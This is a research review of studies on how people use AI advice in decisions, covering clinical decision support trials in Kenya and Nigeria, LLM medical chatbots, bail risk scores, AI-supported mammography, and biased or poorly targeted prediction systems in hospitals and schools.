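The reliance framework by Guo, Hullman and colleagues separately measures how much decisions suffer when people follow advice at the wrong rate and when they follow it in the wrong cases. To do this, it uses an intermediate benchmark, an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did but can choose the cases.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 scans. The AI is right about 80% of the 60 sharp scans and 30% of the 40 blurred ones, and the doctor is right about the rest. The doctor follows the AI on 30 scans.

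| | Ideal user | Ideal user limited to 30 scans | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows AI on sharp scans | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Follows AI on blurred scans | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Right decisions | 76 | 58 | 48 |

The doctor makes 28 fewer right decisions than the ideal user, losing 18 by following the AI too rarely (76 minus 58) and ten by following it on the wrong scans (58 minus 48). Even following every recommendation would have given 60 right decisions, so in this case the hospital would gain more by persuading the doctor to trust the AI than by training the doctor to spot its errors.

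The two problems need different remedies. Berger and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Beyond AI advice*, using the sensitivity measure $d'$ for how well people separate right advice from wrong. The average rates above imply a $d'$ of about 0.4, where 0 means no ability to tell them apart, and a clear reluctance to accept advice. For one set of hotel reviews, people were 51% accurate and the AI 87%, so taking more advice would have solved most of the problem. For book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, so people would have needed to get much better at recognising wrong advice to improve by a large amount.

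### Learning from feedback

In the typical study behind the meta-analysis, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, had no practice and never found out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that these conditions make human-AI combinations look worse than they need to be, because people who don't see outcomes can't learn when to trust a system. They went back to all 74 papers and found only ten in which any participants were told the correct answer after each case (outcome feedback). The table gives their estimates of $g$ for the human-AI combination compared with the better of people alone and AI alone, with 95% credible intervals.

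| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explained its advice | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Overall, the evidence that feedback has an effect is weak. It is stronger in studies where the AI explained its advice, and Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help only when people can check them against outcomes. But that result depends on just 24 comparisons with both explanations and feedback. None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the ones with feedback may have used tasks that suited people better. The direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues controlled for each of the other factors in the original meta-analysis.

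They found no clear benefit from feedback when the AI gave no explanation. This fits the coloured-dot experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, in which people got feedback but still did worse than the aid alone.

Even professionals may not learn from outcomes when an AI has told them what to expect. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 223 physicians, who gave a medicine to a series of fictitious patients. An AI system had labelled each patient as highly or barely sensitive to the medicine. The labels were wrong, because all the patients were equally sensitive. In the first experiment, the medicine was moderately effective for both groups, but the physicians struggled to learn this even though they received enough feedback to work it out.

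A wrong label could survive such feedback. Suppose a medicine works for 60% of patients whatever their label, and a doctor who believes the labels treats 20 "sensitive" patients but only 10 "insensitive" ones. The doctor sees 12 successes in the first group and 6 in the second, which seems to support the labels unless the doctor divides by the number of patients treated. Even with 20 treated patients in each group, chance alone often produces a gap of 15 percentage points between the success rates. Advice can affect which outcomes people see as well as how they interpret them, so a hospital can't assume that experienced staff will eventually notice a system's errors.

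### Recruiters with a better and a worse system

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which higher AI quality gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a better system can lead to worse results overall. The HBS AI Institute quotes the paper's warning that workers may end up "mindlessly following its recommendations without deliberation".

For example, suppose a recruiter who checks an AI's recommendations corrects half of its errors and never changes a right recommendation, but thinks checking is worthwhile only if it corrects at least ten decisions in 100. A 75% accurate AI makes 25 errors in 100 decisions, so the recruiter checks and the final accuracy is 87.5%. An 85% accurate AI makes 15 errors, of which the recruiter could correct only seven or eight, so the recruiter stops checking and the final accuracy is 85%. An unchecked AI would have to be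 more than 87.5% accurate to produce better decisions than the recruiter makes with the 75% accurate AI.

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which the researcher knew from an international test of adult skills. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had an AI described as either about 75% or about 85% accurate (Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). Ethan Mollick, a business professor whose summary Collins quotes, writes that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and made worse decisions.

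Collins disputes much of this. By his reading of the paper's results, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one, which would have scored 85% by itself. If recruiters had been asleep and accepted every recommendation, they would have scored 85% too. Each rejection could turn at most one right answer into a wrong one, so they must have rejected at least 10.6% of the better AI's recommendations, or nearly five of the 44. Collins concludes that firms should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

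Collins also doubts that the headline result would hold up if the experiment were repeated. It came from a different measure, in which recruiters rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5, and it was only just statistically significant. The descriptions of the two systems differed in wording as well as in accuracy ("very well" instead of "well", "a few" mistakes instead of "some"), so nobody can tell which difference mattered. He is more confident in the findings on time and effort.

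The evidence that better AI made decisions worse is therefore weak, since a one-point difference could easily be chance. But by Collins's figures, a system that was ten points more accurate didn't improve the recruiters' decisions. His remedy also assumes that the firm wants to predict only the test score, whereas recruiters in a real firm may be looking for other qualities too.

### Ten medical scenarios and a chatbot

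Most of the systems in the meta-analysis gave a single recommendation. With a chatbot, the user also has to decide what to tell it and which parts of the reply to use. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 1,298 participants in the UK did this.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was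 mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses in each group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
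| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People without a language model named a relevant condition in a little under half of their responses, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of people with one. They were about as good as the other groups at choosing a course of action. GPT-4o alone was 16 percentage points better than Llama 3 at choosing a course of action, but its users did no better than the other groups.

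In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out part of the scenario, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also missed relevant conditions that the models suggested. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones. In nearly half or more of the conversations in which a model had mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer included no relevant condition. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often, yet its users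 listed the fewest on average.

Tests without people would not have predicted these results. The models sometimes scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored under 20% in the experiment. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

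Physicians may gain little from using a language model even when the model alone scores higher than they do. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

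Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much more capable. But the models they tested already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, so better medical knowledge could add little on that measure. A newer model could help by prompting users for missing symptoms and giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. It could also choose the right course of action more often, which the tested models did only 56% of the time. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether such improvements would reach users or only widen the gap between models and the people who use them. Real patients may also behave differently from participants who have just read a scenario, because patients know their own symptoms better but may be more frightened.

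### Independent judgements with a tie-breaker

If people are poor at deciding when to follow advice, an organisation can use a procedure that doesn't require them to. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues test one called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides between them. Nobody has to combine advice with their own evidence, which removes the risk of counting the same evidence twice.

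The ten datasets already contained judgements by people without AI. Berger and colleagues used these judgements to calculate what every possible pair of people would have decided under this procedure, and compared those decisions with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall.

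The gain came from cases where the first person was wrong and the AI was right. The tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of these, while people who received the advice directly changed their minds in only 34%. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, but these cases were less common. The tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer in 47% of them, compared with 80% for people with advice. In the 100 typical cases above, the tree would be right in about 77, four more than people with advice but no more than the AI alone.

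Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with 16 experimental conditions in which the AI explained its output. The tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all used the hotel reviews, where a tie-breaker who is right 51% of the time is little better than chance.

The tree needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of its advantage may come from using more human judgement. A fairer test would also give people with advice a second opinion on difficult cases. Nobody ran the procedure live, and a tie-breaker who knows that every case they see is disputed might judge differently from someone who sees an ordinary mix.

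A stronger AI would also change the comparison. If people are right in a share $h$ of cases, the AI in a share $a$, and all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

$$ha+h^2(1-a)+h(1-h)\,a$$

This is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{a}{1-a}<\left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^2$$

so the tree beats the AI alone only while the AI's odds of being right are below the square of a person's odds. For people who are right 70% of the time, the limit is an AI accuracy of about 84%. For people who are right 80% of the time, it is about 94%.

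The AI systems in these datasets were often much weaker than that. They included a simple statistical model that predicted rearrests with 67% accuracy and a deepfake detector that was right 78% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people 70% of the time, the tree would be right 89% of the time, six points less than the AI alone. But if people responded to that AI's advice as they did in the ten datasets, they would be right only 79% of the time. An organisation that has to leave the final decision to a person could therefore still do better with the tree than with advice.

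## Field trials that measure decisions and outcomes

In most of the experiments so far, participants judged written cases or pictures, and a wrong answer hurt nobody. In field trials, researchers study people doing their real jobs, and the same tool can look helpful or useless depending on what they measure. They can check whether decisions match an expert's, ask reviewers how good the decisions were, or follow what happened to the patients or defendants afterwards.

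### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Penda Health runs affordable clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior doctor to consult. In 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. At first the tool gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. Penda redesigned it in January 2025 so that OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the record whenever a clinician finishes filling in a field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians still make every decision themselves, and they can ignore a yellow signal but have to acknowledge a red one before they continue.

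Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive the new version of the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. The table gives the results for the seven weeks after an introductory month.

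| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that clinicians made treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

During the introductory month, treatment errors had fallen by only 4% and diagnostic errors by 6%, and both differences could have been chance. The tool also ran silently for clinicians who didn't have it, so the researchers could see which alerts they would have received. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who could see the alerts hardly acted on them. Penda then coached its staff, discussed good catches in training sessions and told each clinician how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved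 red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Penda had also made the tool faster and refined its instructions during the first month, but the underlying model never changed. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from getting clinicians to respond to advice that was already good.

Two deaths during the study illustrate the same problem. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after seeing a clinician who was not shown the tool's output, which included several red alerts. In the group whose clinicians could use the tool, an infant with low blood oxygen died after the tool had recommended giving oxygen. This happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

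The error ratings have weaknesses. Two physicians rating the same record agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement would tend to hide a real improvement, so this alone doesn't undermine the result. More seriously, the physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, notes written with the tool had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians rated the records and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate highly. OpenAI also funded the study and helped analyse it.

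Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better after a visit with the tool, compared with 4.3% without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Whether patients look for care elsewhere may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. They were less likely to do so if the reviewers thought their medicines were inappropriate (7.9%) than if they thought them appropriate (12.3%). Someone who wanted an antibiotic and got one may go home satisfied, so a tool that prevents needless prescriptions could lead more patients to look for care elsewhere.

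### Better plans and the same rate of treatment failure

Later in 2025, a mostly different team tested AI Consult in a randomised trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was a patient outcome, treatment failure, which meant that within 14 days the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

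A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 records. Those written with AI Consult had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% and 13%.

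| | Clinic with few failures | Clinic with many failures | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |
| With AI | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 80 of 4,000 (2%) |

The tool prevents a fifth of the failures in each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients are at clinics where failures are common. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate of AI Consult's effect, although its range includes the possibility of no benefit.

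The better plans may have reduced failures, even though the trial was too small to show it clearly. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, the rate would drop from 2% to 1.74%. Under the trial's planning assumptions, researchers would need about 128,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and this trial had roughly one chance in nine. Its main result is therefore weak evidence against a useful improvement in decisions.

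Many of the patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and treatment succeeded for 98% of patients in both groups. Prescribing an antibiotic for a cold is a bad decision, but the patient will usually be well two weeks later. Untreated high blood pressure does its damage over years. A tool could therefore improve decisions about either condition without affecting an outcome measured at 14 days.

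The plans may have looked better without being much better for patients. The researchers checked several specific decisions, and AI Consult made no clear difference to most of them. Among feverish patients, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment (including none when none was needed) with the tool and 46% without it. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. The antibiotic comparison included only 315 patients, but the blood pressure comparison included more than 5,500. A large general improvement should have appeared in some of these figures. The panel may have given higher ratings partly because the notes were fuller. Agweyu and colleagues say they hid which group the clinicians were in when the panel judged treatment failures, but are less clear about whether they did so when it rated the notes.

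It is unclear from the trial which of the three explanations is right, and all may be partly true. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost four cents per patient.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28%. A perfect system would have given better advice in at most the 8% of alerts that the panel did not rate as safe and appropriate, so in this clinic network a more reliable model could have improved far fewer decisions than clinicians could have by responding better to the existing one.

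### Checking plans against the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 660 patients in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each patient first saw a community health worker, who wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined the patient independently, treated them, and afterwards rated both plans without being told which was the revised one. The researchers chose this design because reviewers who only read a record can't notice a symptom that the clinician never wrote down. They also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

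Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the feedback, and in 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. Results on the other measures were less favorable.

| Who or what judged the plans | Problem | Before AI feedback | After AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians reading notes, 59 patients | Any error | 63% | 48% |
| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | Any error | 93% | 90% |
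| On-site physicians, 450 patients | Any error | 64% | 63% |
| Comparison with the physician's own plan | Omits a drug the physician chose | 66% | 64% |
| Laboratory tests | Wrong treatment for one of three conditions | 7.4% | 7.0% |

Only the improvement reported by the academic physicians was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers chose those 59 patients because the on-site physicians saw a large harm in the original plan or a large change after the feedback, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to all patients. But the two groups of physicians disagreed even though they judged the same plans for the same patients.

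Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The feedback led health workers to do more for them, and the academic physicians valued this far more than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risk better. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have known that they had come about something else or were unlikely to keep up demanding treatment.

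Agreement with an on-site physician does not prove that a plan is good either. Tests were consistent with anaemia in 10.9% of the patients in that comparison, but the physicians' own plans missed almost all of these cases (10.0% of patients), so a health worker whose plans matched the physicians' exactly would have missed them too.

The laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, were mixed. AI feedback led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. It also led them to add 42 tests for anaemia and urinary infections, of which only two were positive. One health worker dropped a malaria test that would have been positive but kept the drug, although the model had advised confirming malaria before starting treatment.

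The overall effect was small partly because much of the advice would have moved plans away from what the physician would do. The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. By the researchers' GPT-5 classification, 53% of these would have moved the plan closer to the physician's and 35% further away. Health workers adopted 37% of the first group and 34% of the second, so they barely distinguished between the two. If the physician's plan is a fair standard, more trust in this system would have led them to adopt more bad changes as well as more good ones.

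Missing information explains only a small part of the gap in Kano. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's description of the symptoms instead of the health worker's, its advice about tests moved closer to the physician's choices, but its advice about drugs barely improved. This result illustrates Goldman's distinction between sound reasoning and sound inputs.

The study has no patient outcomes, because nobody received treatment based on the health workers' plans. The health workers knew this, which may have changed how carefully they wrote the plans. The study shows that note reviewers can see a large improvement that a physician who examined the patient doesn't, and Penda's error figures depend on such reviewers. But it doesn't refute the results from Nairobi, where the staff, the software and the effort to get people to use it were different.

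### Judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Even a study that follows everybody for years would miss some of the outcomes needed to tell whether a court's decisions were right. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, which lets the person go without depositing money. Suppose the right decision is cash bail for people who would commit a new crime on a signature bond, and a signature bond for everyone else. If a judge demands bail, nobody finds out what the person would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known answer.

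Checking only the people who got signature bonds would be misleading, because a judge who demands bail from almost everybody could have an excellent record among the few who don't have to pay and still impose bail needlessly on hundreds of others.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used a randomised trial to deal with this. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, together with a recommendation for or against cash bail. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 cases in each group.

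| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 190 | 180 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 560 | 550 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 250 | 270 |

Let $N$ be the number of people in each group who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Nobody knows $N$, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge alone demands bail needlessly from $N-560$ people, and the judge with the score from $N-550$. The difference is

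$$(N-550)-(N-560)=10$$

whatever $N$ is. In this example the score leads to ten fewer signature bonds followed by a crime and ten more needless demands for bail, so the total number of errors stays the same. The calculation works only if the score affects people solely through the judge's decision, which is why defendants did not know whether the judge had seen it.

No court let the score decide alone, but the researchers could calculate its recommendation for every case. They could see what people did after a judge gave them a signature bond, even if the score had recommended bail. But if the judge demanded bail and the score recommended a signature bond, they couldn't see what the person would have done if given one, so they calculated the best and worst possible results of following the score. The range between them is narrow when such cases are rare, and in this trial the score was usually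 harsher than the judge when they disagreed.

The researchers tested a language model, Llama 3, in the same way. They gave it the information behind the score and asked it for a decision. The table compares each alternative with the judge alone in 1,891 first-arrest cases, using new crime as the outcome.

| | Needless cash bail | Signature bond followed by a new crime |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with score | No clear difference | No clear difference |
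| Score alone | More | No clear difference |
| Llama 3 alone | More | No clear difference |

The judge agreed with the score's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still went against it in more than a quarter of cases. Following it every time would have meant more needless bail without clearly preventing more crime. So, unlike in Nairobi, persuading the judge to follow more of the advice would probably have been a mistake.

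The comparison depends on how much each kind of error matters. The judge alone clearly did better than the score alone if a needless demand for bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a signature bond followed by a crime. If it counts for less, the data don't show which is better. The score alone did not clearly do better at any weighting that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried, from a hundredth to a hundred times. They also looked for cases in which judges should see the score, and found them only among people with fairly high scores and a warning about violence. Showing judges the score only in those cases would lower the error rate by about one percentage point.

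These are interim results from one county, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. The definition of a right decision is also crude, because it counts bail as correct for anybody who would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if they would have paid the bail and committed the crime anyway. Llama 3 is an old model by 2026 standards, and it was given only the facts used to calculate the score, while a judge at a hearing can learn much more. Its poor result is weak evidence of what a newer model with the full case file could do.

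### A screening trial with better results

AI support improved detection in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the trial's AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) counts interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are a useful check on a screening programme because they include the cancers that radiologists missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading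 for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, among 105,934 women.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction. But it amounts to about 82 cancers compared with 93, and a gap of 11 could easily be chance. The trial's formal conclusion was that AI support was "noninferior", meaning that it didn't raise the rate by more than a margin set in advance. ecancer also reports that women in the AI group were less likely to have an aggressive or advanced cancer diagnosed in the following two years.

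The evidence on detection is stronger. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in earlier analyses of the trial, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, gives a sensitivity of 73.8% for standard reading and a specificity of 98.5% for both groups. Combining these figures gives approximate results per 1,000 women.

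| | Standard reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | About 80% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support therefore found more cancers with less work and without recalling a larger share of healthy women. How much the women gained is less certain. Radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may have made treatment easier. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Only longer follow-up, including deaths from breast cancer, could show how many belong to each group.

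Several features of screening make it easier for good advice to improve decisions. A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist exactly where to look, and the established response to a suspicious finding is to call the woman back for more tests. In Nairobi a red alert could concern anything from a missing temperature reading to the wrong drug, and clinicians had to decide each time whether to reopen a plan they had already made. The Swedish system's risk scores also determined how many radiologists read each scan, so it affected the work even without radiologists accepting its advice. The trial compared two complete ways of screening, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the marks and how much from choosing which scans got a second reader.

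## Systems in use whose accurate predictions did not settle what to do

Many predictions, unlike a suspicious mammogram, have no established response. Schools, courts and hospitals use systems that predict what will happen to a person without indicating what to do about it. Most of the evidence on these systems comes from records of ordinary use, so researchers have to infer what would have happened without them.

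### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is. But deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought requires knowing whether dancing causes rain, which even a perfect forecast wouldn't show.

Let $X_0$ be the action, $Y$ the outcome and $\pi(X_0,Y)$ the payoff. The gain from doing slightly more of the action is

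$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0}=\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial X_0}+\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The term $\partial\pi/\partial X_0$ is the direct value of the action. An umbrella's direct value depends on whether it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction of $Y$. The product after the plus sign is the value of changing $Y$, and estimating it requires knowing how the action affects $Y$. This product is zero for an umbrella because umbrellas don't affect the weather, but it is the only term that matters for a rain dance, which has no direct value.

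The example of Systems A and B was an umbrella problem because each patient was ill or healthy whatever the doctor did, and the doctor knew how much treatment would help. But if the action is meant to change the outcome, as when a school tries to stop a student dropping out, the probability of that outcome isn't enough to choose an action.

### Costs in place of needs

Two of the same researchers, Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan, later studied a system that accurately predicted the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, these tools cover about 200 million people a year.

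For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the top 5% of scores, costs averaged \$35,541 for Black patients and \$34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost \$1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because poverty makes care harder to get and because Black patients trust doctors less and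 get different treatment from them. A Black patient could therefore be sicker than a White patient with the same score.

Good calibration does not prevent this problem. Gopalan and Hu proved their guarantee only for decisions whose payoff depends on the predicted outcome, which in this case is cost. An insurer could use the scores as they are to decide how much money to set aside, but a hospital could not use them that way to find its sickest patients.

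The researchers then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. The table compares two of them by the patients they placed in the top 3%.

| | Model of total cost | Model of chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all costs from the top 3% | 16.5% | 12.1% |
| Black share of the top 3% | 14.1% | 26.7% |

A developer who judged the models by how well they found expensive patients would choose the cost model, but switching to the other model would nearly double the share of Black patients. In a separate simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the original algorithm's cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

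The hospital wants to enrol the patients who would benefit most from the programme, but even a perfect measure of illness might not identify them. Finding them requires an estimate of how much the programme would help each patient. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems avoid making this estimate by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

### Warnings without a known remedy

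Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicted a more suitable outcome, whether a student would graduate from high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 students who had received a prediction in eighth grade. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The system's area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well it separated students who graduated on time from those who did not, was 0.80, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

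The scores ranked students less well across racial groups. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was about 80%, White students had scores of around 35% and non-White students around 60%. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore reach the White students first, although both groups were equally at risk.

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to estimate whether the labels helped. The system added a margin of about three percentage points to each student's predicted chance of graduating, and labelled the student high-risk if the result was below 78.5%. Students just above and just below this line are almost alike except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the line estimates the label's effect. Among 1,888 students within one point of the line, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 points compared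 with the moderate-risk label. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the labels may have helped a great deal or not at all.

This design could also miss some benefits of the system. If counsellors gave the same extra attention to students on both sides of the line, there would be no jump, even if all of those students benefited. The design can't show what happened to students with much lower scores either.

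The state recommended that schools look at high-risk students first, and about two thirds of districts logged in to the system at least once a year. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what schools did in response, so little is known about how they used the warnings. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools in the Midwest. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and low grades hadn't changed.

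A better prediction might not have helped, even with an effective remedy. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts. Among the 11% of students each model ranked as most at risk, 61% of those chosen by the full model graduated, compared with 68% of those chosen by the school model. Suppose extra help raises anyone's chance of graduating by five percentage points unless they are almost certain to graduate already. Giving it to 11% of a year group of 65,000 would then produce about 360 more graduates whichever model chose the students, even though the full model is better at finding future dropouts.

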